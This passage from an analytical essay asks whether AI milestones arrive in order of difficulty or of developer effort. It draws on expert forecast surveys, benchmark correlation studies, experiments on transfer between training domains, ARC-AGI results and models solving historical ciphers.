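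That conclusion is hard to accept for the reinforcement learning tasks. Text about security can get into a training set by accident, but someone has to build or buy a training environment. Perhaps the security tasks came in a large bundle of software tasks and nobody at Moonshot thought of them as hacking practice. The unfiltered model seems to have had some deliberate security training, of an unknown amount, though Moonshot had probably not made hacking a goal.

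The same may be true of Mythos Preview. A developer could include a few thousand security tasks among its coding tasks and still say, more or less honestly, that it hadn't explicitly trained the model to hack. Anthropic's statement and the rival explanation would then both be partly right, and the question would be how much those tasks contributed. For K3.1 Pro, they seem to account for a minority of the gain. That is limited evidence for Anthropic's account, since the two companies' training mixtures may have little in common.

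### Effort on code, or a shared difficulty

Training effort on code appears to have caused much of the rise in hacking ability. Whether this supports the effort explanation depends on what we compare hacking ability with.

AI has progressed further in hacking than in housework because companies spent their money on models that could write and repair software, which customers pay for. Those models learned to read unfamiliar code, run programs and carry on through long tasks, so the market for programming tools indirectly improved their hacking. If developers had put the same resources into household robots and neglected code, hacking ability would almost certainly have come later.

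Difficulty explains more about when hacking ability emerged than about when coding ability did. A model can hardly exploit a program that it can't understand, so even a company that cared only about security would have had to teach its model a great deal of programming first. Incentives could not easily have reversed that order. The two abilities were also hard to separate, even for Moonshot, which had a reason to limit hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Its filter moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, but the released version still solved 81 percent of the tasks.

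In the toy model's terms, coding and security share much of the required work. Once developers had done that work for coding, security needed comparatively little more. A forecast based only on security spending would therefore have placed progress in security later than it came.

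## The order experts forecast in 2016 and the order that occurred

Asking specialists in advance is one way to judge a milestone's difficulty without looking at when AI reached it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Some of the forecasts were very good. Respondents expected a program able to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020, and one appeared in 2019. But they also expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for university students. AI almost certainly reached the Putnam level first.

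### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015. By the end of June 2016, 352 had replied, most of them from universities. Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of respondents about each milestone, as few as 24 for the video game StarCraft.

The survey's wording is unusually helpful for separating difficulty from effort. Respondents were to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, ignoring whether any lab would want to.

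Some respondents named the years by which they gave a milestone a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. Others gave its chances within fixed periods, such as ten years. Either way, each person supplied three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them (a cumulative gamma distribution, which rises from 0 towards 1) and averaged the curves of all *n* people:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

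The median forecast is the time *t* at which F(t) reaches 0.5.

The two versions of the question should give matching answers, but often they didn't. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), Patrick Levermore notes that people asked to name a year gave AI an even chance of writing a top-40 song within ten years, while people asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5 percent.

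The survey's most famous success depends on this choice. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander was amazed that the experts had predicted good high-school history essays for 2023, exactly the year he thought AI managed them. But 2023 is the plain median among people who named a year. The fitted curves, which combine both versions, give 2026.

### Forecast and actual dates

The forecasts below are the fitted medians, counted from 2016. The effort column is a rough judgement.

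| Milestone | Forecast | Reached | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Not by 2023 | Very little |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | Moderate, by specialists |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not yet | Little until the mid-2020s, then large |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | 2022 | Not by 2023 | Substantial for a few years |
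| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | Heavy |
| Assemble any LEGO set with a general-purpose robot | 2024 | Not by 2023 | Very little |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | Heavy, through general language models |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Not yet | Very heavy, counting all self-driving |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Not by 2023 | Little aimed at fiction |
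| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | 2050 | By 2026 | Heavy, through mathematics training |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026 | Heavy |

The dates from 2019 to 2023 come from Alexander, and he and Levermore agree on the four milestones that nobody had reached by 2023. Robots are now close to the laundry milestone. They fold reliably in some tests, but the French start-up's towel-folding machine was still slower than a person. Driverless taxis carry passengers only in areas their makers have mapped, and a truck driver has to drive outside such areas.

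The two mathematics dates are inferences. An IMO gold medal in 2025 doesn't prove that AI had reached the level of the best Putnam entrants, since 26 students outscored the models that earned it. But by the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models were producing hundreds of research results, mostly from single prompts. A lab with such models could surely have matched the best Putnam entrants within a year, which is all that "feasible" required. The research milestone is more debatable, because it also requires the system to come up with the theorems it proves.

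### How well the two orders match

Several milestones have no date, so the usual rank correlation formulas don't apply. But we can still compare milestones two at a time. If AI has reached one and not the other, we know which came first. Let *C* be the number of pairs that came in the forecast order and *D* the number that came in the opposite order. A simple rank correlation is then

γ = (C − D) / (C + D),

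which is 1 for a perfect forecast of the order, 0 for one no better than chance, and −1 for a perfectly reversed one.

1. Eleven milestones make 55 pairs. In 2023 AI had reached three of the eleven, so 28 pairs consisted of two unreached milestones and had no order yet. That leaves 27.
2. Poker, Python and essays came in the forecast order, which gives three matching pairs.
3. Poker beat seven of the eight unreached milestones, as forecast, but should have come after Angry Birds. Python gives five matches and three mismatches, and essays give four of each.
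4. In total, *C* is 19 and *D* is 8, so γ = 11/27, or about 0.41.

In 2023, the experts seemed to have had a moderately good sense of the order. The two mathematics milestones have since been reached, ahead of laundry and trucks, which adds four mismatches and lowers γ to 7/31 (0.23). If Angry Birds, StarCraft, LEGO and the bestseller also have still not been reached, there are eight more mismatches and γ is −1/39, practically zero.

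Mathematics accounts for the whole fall. The experts had forecast late dates for it, which counted in their favour for years because no AI system could do it yet.

We can't judge the experts' accuracy from eleven hand-picked milestones, but the experts did little better in a fuller test. Levermore scored all 32 forecasts as of February 2023, when he judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones. He used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.21 in his first version and 0.19 after revisions. When he randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest.

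A tougher comparison is with someone who knew that ten of the 32 would arrive but had no idea which. That person would give each a 31 percent chance and score

0.3125 × 0.6875 ≈ 0.215.

The experts did only a little better than that. This is a harsh test, because they didn't know the total in advance and Levermore's rounding probably hurt their results. Still, it suggests that much of their success came from guessing the overall pace.

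Levermore found that writing and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly. We should see roughly this pattern if developers' choices changed the order. In the table, the four milestones that heavy effort has helped AI reach all arrived early, by about three years for Python and essays and by decades for mathematics. Angry Birds and laundry, which received little effort before their forecast dates, are at least four years late. StarCraft fits the pattern less well, and trucks hardly fit it at all, since enormous spending has at best kept trucks on schedule.

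The same pattern would appear if the experts had misjudged difficulty. They answered a few months after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a Go champion, so they had good reason to think AI would master games quickly. They also put the hardest human accomplishments last, as they would if they judged difficulty for AI by what people find hard. The later surveys help separate these explanations because they show what experts thought before most of the money went into mathematics.

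### How the later surveys moved the dates

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers from the same two conferences nearly the same questions between June and August 2022, and 738 replied. Alexander compares the plain medians, so his 2016 dates differ slightly from the fitted ones above.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years later |
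| Laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | 5.5 years later |
| LEGO | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year later |
| Bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | 14 years earlier |
| Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | 24 years earlier |
| Research mathematics | 2066 | 2037 | 29 years earlier |

This favours misjudged difficulty as the explanation, at least for mathematics. By mid-2022 developers had done little specialised work on mathematics compared with what followed, yet the experts had already moved their forecast for the Putnam to within a year or so of when AI probably reached that level. By then they had mostly seen the general progress of language models.

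In other respects the 2022 forecasts were poor. Respondents expected a poker program of World Series standard in 2027, although one had already appeared in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, according to the judges, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order of milestones at only 0.1 to 0.2.

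He suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task that seemed fairly hard. Six years sounds as reasonable in 2022 as it did in 2016, so the forecast date gets later when the question is asked later. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if respondents had given the same number of years both times.

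*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next survey, conducted in October 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. It expanded the pool to researchers published in six venues and received 2,778 replies, with around 250 estimates per task. Forecasts for 21 of the 32 original milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year. The forecast for writing a bestseller moved about six years closer, while those for laundry, LEGO, StarCraft and Angry Birds each moved by less than a year.

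The forecast for research mathematics hardly changed either. The 2023 respondents gave it 22 years. They gave 27 years, the longest forecast for any of the 39 tasks, to a new item, solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem less than three years later. The question ruled out human help beyond the initial request, so this result may not strictly qualify, depending on how OpenAI did it, but the forecast was clearly far too late.

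### Angry Birds

The 2016 experts expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, though hardly any large developer had a reason to pursue it. In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a catapult at pigs sheltering behind blocks. Jochen Renz, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, organised the first contest between programs and people in Sydney in 2012, and the people won. The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine* describes 16 contestants who had five weeks to build their programs.

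The contest became an annual event at AI conferences. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* explains that a program receives only screenshots and has no access to the game's internal physics. It must work out what is on the screen, predict how a pile of blocks will collapse, and choose a shot, on levels it has never seen. Humans were still unbeaten in 2017, when Sebastian Rudolph of TU Dresden won, according to the university's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*.

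Deep learning, which had transformed other games by then, made little difference in Angry Birds. *Angry AI Birds* quotes the organisers as saying that no program based on it had reached the semi-finals and that even the best programs were far worse than good human players. Most programs looked for a good shot with the current bird and didn't plan for the next one.

Some of this looks like real difficulty, since entrants worked on the problem for years and household robots also have trouble predicting how physical objects will behave. But Angry Birds gives an automatic score and lets a player restart a level, so it meets most of the conditions for training by practice. Contest programming and mathematics met similar conditions, and companies supplied computing power and staff to work on them. The Angry Birds entrants were mostly small teams, and a victory would have earned a company very little.

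There appears to be no published contest result for a general-purpose model from 2026. Such a result would be more informative than another decade of small entries. If a current model won at its first attempt, we would know that the task had mainly required better general methods. If a leading lab trained a model on the game for a year and still lost, the experts would have been badly wrong about its difficulty. For now, Angry Birds is like tropical diseases in combining little effort with late success.

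### Historical ciphers

Old ciphers attracted even less attention from AI companies, but many of them fell within weeks in the autumn of 2026. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of one case. A man named Carter Leffer asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to see whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model did the rest:

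1. It looked through the unbroken messages and picked the one it judged most promising.
2. It noticed that another message might have a related text.
3. After trying various approaches, it settled on a crib, a guess at some of the original words. The guess was a place name written twice, "ROSENOW ROSENOW".
4. It wrote a simulator of the Enigma machine, and a version of the bombe, the device that wartime codebreakers used to search for settings consistent with a crib.
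5. It ran the search until it found the key and could read the message.

*GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) recounts how another user solved a set of German radio messages from the First World War. The messages came from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers. They use the ADFGVX cipher, which replaces each character with two letters that give its row and column in a six-by-six table. In one version of the table, P becomes FX.

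The engineer Carter Church had ChatGPT-6 Astra decode an 1809 letter written on Napoleon's orders, giving it one image, with 24 rows of symbols, and a single prompt (Tyson, *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, 2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the news agency AFP in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’*, 2026).

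OpenAI doesn't appear to have trained the model for this, though it hasn't published enough to rule that out. Simple ciphers are easy to generate and check by the million, so the model's training may well have included some. But probably nobody built a training environment around Napoleonic dispatches, and reading them has almost no commercial value.

However, solving a cipher draws on several skills that developers had invested in training. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, lists what makes a historical problem suitable for current models, including digitised sources, a use for several languages, and solutions that involve writing special-purpose code. He thinks the most important factor is whether anyone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. Ciphers fit all of these criteria well. A wrong key almost always produces gibberish,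 so the model can check its own attempts.

"Unsolved for 217 years" exaggerates the difficulty, because few people can have spent long on any one letter. Nobody seems to have made a dated forecast for these ciphers, so it is hard to say how early they were solved. The best evidence is that most of Tomokiyo's list was solved in about a month, although hobbyists had been using language models for years. A burst of enthusiasm may have helped, but it looks as if the new model could do something its predecessors could not. The ciphers are therefore a case of early success with little focused effort. Since at least some skilled people and earlier models had failed to solve the messages, transfer seems a better explanation than an easy task.

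### What the experts were really forecasting

Judging whether AI has reached a milestone often takes interpretation. Levermore thought in February 2023 that AI could not yet write a history essay worth a high grade, while Alexander counted that milestone as reached that year. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players in 2019, but the milestone requires beating the best players in half of all games using only video of the screen. Only 24 people answered that question, so its exact place in the forecast order means little. The gap of decades between laundry and mathematics is too large for small samples to explain.

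Some milestones may also be feasible without anyone having shown it, and Levermore warns that his count of successes is probably too low for this reason. Perhaps one of the richest labs could have built a champion Angry Birds player in 2019 if it had spent a year on it. In that case the experts' forecast was correct, and the result in the table reflects only a lack of effort. The same could be true of the LEGO milestone.

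The instruction to ignore labs' choices doesn't fully remove effort from the forecasts, because it covers only the final year of work. What a lab can do in 2026 depends on methods, data and hardware that others developed over the previous ten years. Someone who expected a robotics boom after 2016 would have given an early date for laundry because they overestimated both the funding for robotics and the progress of robots.

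The median respondent to the 2022 survey thought that AI progress over the previous decade would have been 25 percent lower with half as many researchers, 35 percent lower with half the funding, and 50 percent lower with half the work on training data. In the toy model, where progress is proportional to effort, all three answers would be 50 percent, so the experts evidently believed that extra staff and money bring diminishing returns. However, their answers were about AI as a whole. A single neglected field might lose less from a cut, since it can borrow methods from other fields, or gain more from an increase, since so few people have worked on it.

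## Whether training in one domain improves others

Developers have less control over the order of milestones when training in one domain improves performance in others, an effect called transfer. If transfer is strong, work in any domain helps all of them, and easier tasks come first whatever developers prefer. The order follows developers' choices if transfer is weak, because each domain then advances only through work on that domain.

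The toy model can make this more exact. Suppose task B needs *k* times as much work as task A, and a fraction *t* of the effort on either task also counts towards the other. The most a developer can do for B is to spend everything on it. A then still receives *t* units of effort for every unit that B receives, so B finishes first only if

t < 1/k.

Suppose task A needs 100 units of work and task B needs 300. If more than a third of the effort spent on one task transfers to the other, A will be finished first however the effort is divided. If B is ten times as hard as A, the threshold is a tenth. Test scores don't convert neatly into a value of *t*, the fraction of effort that transfers, but experiments can show whether *t* is close to zero for a given pair of domains.

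### One component behind the scores

A new model usually beats its predecessor on many tests at once. For example, Google announced Gemini 3 with leading scores on 19 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine how closely such scores move together.

Imagine a chart on which each model is a point, with its score on one test measured across and its score on another measured upwards. If models that do well on one test also do well on the other, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the second is the longest direction at right angles to it. For two tests on the same scale with a positive correlation *r*, the first component holds a share

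(1 + r) / 2

of the variance, the total spread of the points. That is 90 percent if the correlation is 0.8. The method works in the same way with dozens of tests. If 20 tests were completely unrelated, each component would hold about 5 percent.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component explained about half the variance. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions. A single number for general ability therefore predicts most of a model's scores fairly well.

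The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than expected from random numbers. Models scored high on it if they were unusually good at acting as agents, such as by operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and unusually bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

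Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such a large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Developers' choices could change the order of milestones much more easily in the contingent world.

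Epoch AI also compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. These correlations do little to support the deep world, because models released years apart would rank in a similar order on almost any test in either world.

Suppose two abilities have nothing to do with each other, but developers improve both every year. If *s* is the spread in scores due to release dates and *e* is the spread due to everything else, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

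s² / (s² + e²).

In a sample covering many years, *s* might be three times *e*, which gives a correlation of 0.9. In a sample covering a few months, *s* might be a third of *e*, which gives a correlation of 0.1, even though the abilities are equally unrelated in both samples.

Two features of the analysis may also exaggerate the first component. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably makes the benchmarks seem to agree more than they do. The *ADELE technical blog*, by a team that defines abilities in advance instead of deriving them from scores, objects that most of the benchmarks tested reasoning and mathematics. A narrow set of tests can't show that models have only one to three abilities. The blog adds that such a conclusion is hard to reconcile with models' uneven abilities.

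Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this pattern "Claudiness" and considers it a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, in which a model's abilities depend on what its developer focuses on. If a single ability determined performance in every domain, the work on agents should have improved the models' mathematics just as much.

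### How Claude caught up in mathematics

Claude was once weak in mathematics, but by November 2026 it had supplied the decisive idea for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If Anthropic closed the gap by training Claude on much more mathematics, that fits the contingent world. If Claude's mathematics improved along with its other abilities, the earlier gap meant little and the deep world looks more likely.

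Anthropic hasn't published enough to settle this. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a test on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest, so Anthropic was paying attention to mathematics by then. But companies often test skills they haven't tried to improve as well as ones they have, so the test doesn't show whether Anthropic was trying to improve the model's mathematics. Anthropic describes the training after pretraining only as "substantial" and aimed at producing an assistant with the right values.

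Some of the improvement may have come from Claude's older strengths in coding and agentic work. Its August work on the zeta function involved coordinating many copies of itself, and writing the November proof in Lean was a form of programming. A model trained mainly as a coding agent would have an advantage at both. This transfer from coding to mathematics would help more with carrying out ideas than with coming up with them.

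### Practising for a kind of test

Controlled experiments can separate causes that benchmark scores leave tangled. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, asked why newer language models outperformed older ones that had used the same amount of computing. They collected 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. The two tests were MMLU, the multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They fitted the equation

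A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here *A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point below which a model can only guess, and *r* is the accuracy it gets by guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, about 100,000 for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer models' developers had already trained them on such material.

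To check this explanation, the researchers created the advantage themselves by giving some of the older models a single pass through the extra questions. This raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Once every model had further training on the questions, that gap disappeared as well.

On two other tests, one of grade-school questions and one of common sense, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned it as a continuation. They had a large advantage when the same questions appeared as multiple choice. Developers had evidently trained them to take multiple-choice tests, a skill that helps with such tests in any subject without adding knowledge of the subject.

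These results support both of Epoch AI's worlds. Among models with equal computing power, progress that looked general came mostly from practice for particular kinds of test, as expected in the contingent world. But computing power also raised scores on both tests, and after the extra training it explained more than 95 percent of the variation between models. Pretraining seems to improve many abilities at once, perhaps because they share an underlying ability or because the text covers so many subjects.

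The experiment also suggests that milestone dates can be misleading. Some abilities had seemed to appear suddenly in large models, but much smaller models showed them too after training on the task. A developer who had focused on the task could have reached the same score earlier, with a smaller model.

### Reinforcement learning in six domains

The largest recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, which could transfer differently. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a training set of 92,000 checkable tasks in six domains. For their main experiment, they drew 3,000 tasks from each domain. They trained separate copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 on each domain's tasks and another copy on all 18,000, then tested every copy in all six domains.

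| Domain | Example of a task | Gain from training in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve a contest problem with a short answer | Clear, mostly on easier tests |
| Code | Write a short program that passes its tests | Clear, mostly on easier tests |
| Science | Answer a question from a university subject | Clear |
| Logic | Work out from clues who lives in which house | Small |
| Simulation | Predict a program's output without running it | Small |
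| Tables | Answer a question using figures from several tables | Small |

The model improved substantially at logic, simulation and table tasks only when it was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference. Qwen was pretrained on far more mathematics, code and science than logic puzzles, so training on almost any kind of reasoning helped it apply what it had already learned in those three subjects.

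They found further evidence by giving models many attempts at each problem. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the smaller trained model did better than the original with fewer attempts, but the original caught up once each had 64. The original could therefore already find the answers, and training had mainly made the model find them more often. On the logic puzzles, the trained model kept its lead, which suggests it had learned something new.

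When training on code improves a model's mathematics, part of the gain comes from the mathematics in its pretraining text, so we should also count the effort that went into writing and collecting that text. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, though the effect was much weaker in other model families. A gain in mathematics after training on something else is therefore poor evidence that the model learned a general skill.

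Training in other domains also helped less on harder problems. The gain was much smaller on AIME problems than on ordinary contest problems, and there was almost none on the tests where models started out worst. The milestones that attract attention are usually difficult, so transfer may be weakest where it would most affect their order.

Training in one domain can even harm performance in a neighbouring one. In a separate comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller model on mathematics of mixed difficulty and another mostly on hard problems. The copy trained mostly on hard problems scored higher on AIME (21.7 versus 15.8 percent) but lower on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs (73.1 versus 82.3 percent).

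On each test, the copy trained on all six domains did about as well as the copy trained on the relevant domain, or better. Cheng and colleagues then trained a small model on the full set of tasks and compared it with three others of the same size that had been trained mainly on mathematics or science. Their model scored 39.4 percent on the logic puzzles, where none of the others scored more than 1 percent. On a standard mathematics test, it scored 77.3 percent, and the best of the others scored 87.0 percent.

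A developer can therefore improve six domains at once with little interference, but still has to supply tasks for all six. This is close to what we would expect if focused training effort, rather than intrinsic difficulty, set the order of AI milestones.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Transfer also depends on how a developer trains the model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models that reason before answering. Most of those that did well in mathematics had improved little in other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning tended to transfer their gains, whereas models trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitation) often became worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

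The researchers then ran a controlled comparison with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained two copies on the same mathematics questions and nothing else. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The other made its own attempts, and a program rewarded it for correct answers. The table gives averages over four tests in each group.

| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
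|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning: science, code, planning, medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. But imitation more than halved the average in the last group, while reinforcement learning raised it by 7.5 points. The score on code was 29.7 percent before training, 21.9 percent for the copy trained by imitation, and 40.6 percent for the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

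The gain in other reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of it comes from a single planning test. On that test, the score rose from 10.7 percent to 65.4 percent with reinforcement learning and to 68.6 percent with imitation. Since two such different methods produced nearly the same gain, it seems likely that the original model often failed to give its answers in the expected form. Without the planning test, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2 percent.

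Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that is sensitive to such cases. They divide the average percentage gain in other domains by the average percentage gain in mathematics, and multiply by 100. On other reasoning tasks, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 80, but only about 15 when the planning test is left out. The remaining transfer is real but fairly modest.

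The methods probably produce different results because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so training mostly makes some of its existing habits more common. Imitation trains it to reproduce another model's wording, including details unrelated to mathematics. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did. The words reinforcement learning affected most included "But" and "So", which mark steps in an argument, while imitation affected many words irrelevant to the task.

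NVIDIA's small contest model got most of its improvement from imitation, so its gains may have carried over to other domains less than those of the large reasoning models. The same amount of training effort in one domain can improve or worsen performance in others, depending on the method.

Researchers running any of these experiments must also make sure that a gain really is transfer. If the training tasks include close copies of the test questions, the model may simply remember the answers. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked for this by comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, on subjects as varied as mathematics, ciphers and airline customer service. The search covered identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But such a check covers only one stage of training. It can't rule out that the model had been trained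 on similar questions in pretraining, and the Guru results suggest that this earlier exposure is important.

### Chess and an undisclosed game

Chess is an example of how gains from domain-specific data can look like general progress. Chess games are recorded as lists of moves, so training a language model to predict the next token in these lists also trains it to choose moves. If OpenAI added a large number of games to GPT-4's pretraining data, as Karpathy believes, that would have improved the model's chess directly, without any general gain in planning.

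One could test this by comparing chess with a game for which nobody added training data. If models improved by similar amounts at both games from one generation to the next, the chess data would matter little, but if they improved only at chess, the data would explain nearly all of that improvement.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a set of puzzles, similar to chess puzzles, that Epoch AI built from a game it keeps secret. Models have become better at them, although probably no developer has trained a model on that game after pretraining. Models also rebuild large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Some reasoning skills evidently carry over to unfamiliar material, at least when the new task resembles those that developers train on.

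### ARC-AGI

The researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, first published in 2019, so that preparation would help as little as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule. People can solve the puzzles without training, so a model with good general reasoning should be able to as well.

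The third and latest version, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026 and replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are new to the game.

| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Best entry in the annual contest | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% |
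| December 2026 | Best entry in the annual contest | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | Best general model | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| July to September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |

The ARC Prize offered large sums for a puzzle contest, though they were small by the AI industry's standards. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 contest. The winners received $25,000, and a grand prize of $700,000 went unclaimed. The organisers offered $2 million in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and shared a $150,000 bonus. Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending 500 times the 2026 prize fund on training environments in a single year.

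Training on ARC puzzles helped a good deal with the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network that had never seen ordinary text on about a thousand ARC puzzles for an hour and a half. The training data included the example pairs from the puzzles it would have to solve, but not their answers. The network solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles, more than many large language models. It solved only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so the second version was much harder to prepare for in this way.

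In the Guru experiments, training in other domains barely helped with ARC puzzles. Direct training didn't achieve much at that scale either, as even the larger Guru model, which had trained on ARC puzzles, solved only 7.6 percent of those in the test. Faisal attributes the progress of 2026 partly to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each new puzzle while solving it. Designing the adaptation is a form of focused effort, but it doesn't require the developer to have seen the puzzle's rule before.

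On ARC-AGI-3, much of the improvement came without any training. OpenAI's engineers were surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that they let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and condensed older material when it took up too much space. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

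In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software that has the model write its theory of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. On the public games, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13 percent with the official software and 95 percent with theirs.

GPT-6 Astra showed a similar difference later in the year. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, it scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter for OpenAI's own system.

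A low score can come from a poor set-up, in which case it is weak evidence about either difficulty or training. By July 2026, newer models running in better software could play the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost as efficiently as people, although every leading model had scored below 1 percent in March. The March scores alone could have been read as evidence that unfamiliar games were intrinsically hard for language models. The newer models had presumably acquired most of the skill through training on code and other long tasks, which makes ARC-AGI-3 one of the better examples of transfer.

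The later results are harder to interpret because the organisers published 25 of the games, and a developer could have built thousands of similar ones for training. GPT-6 Astra's score may have risen because OpenAI trained it on such games, or because the model was better at everything.

### From small models to the largest

The controlled experiments used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the reinforcement learning studies used models with at most 32 billion. Training the smaller Guru model took about three days on 160 processors. Leading developers train much larger models on far more tasks, and transfer might work differently at that scale.

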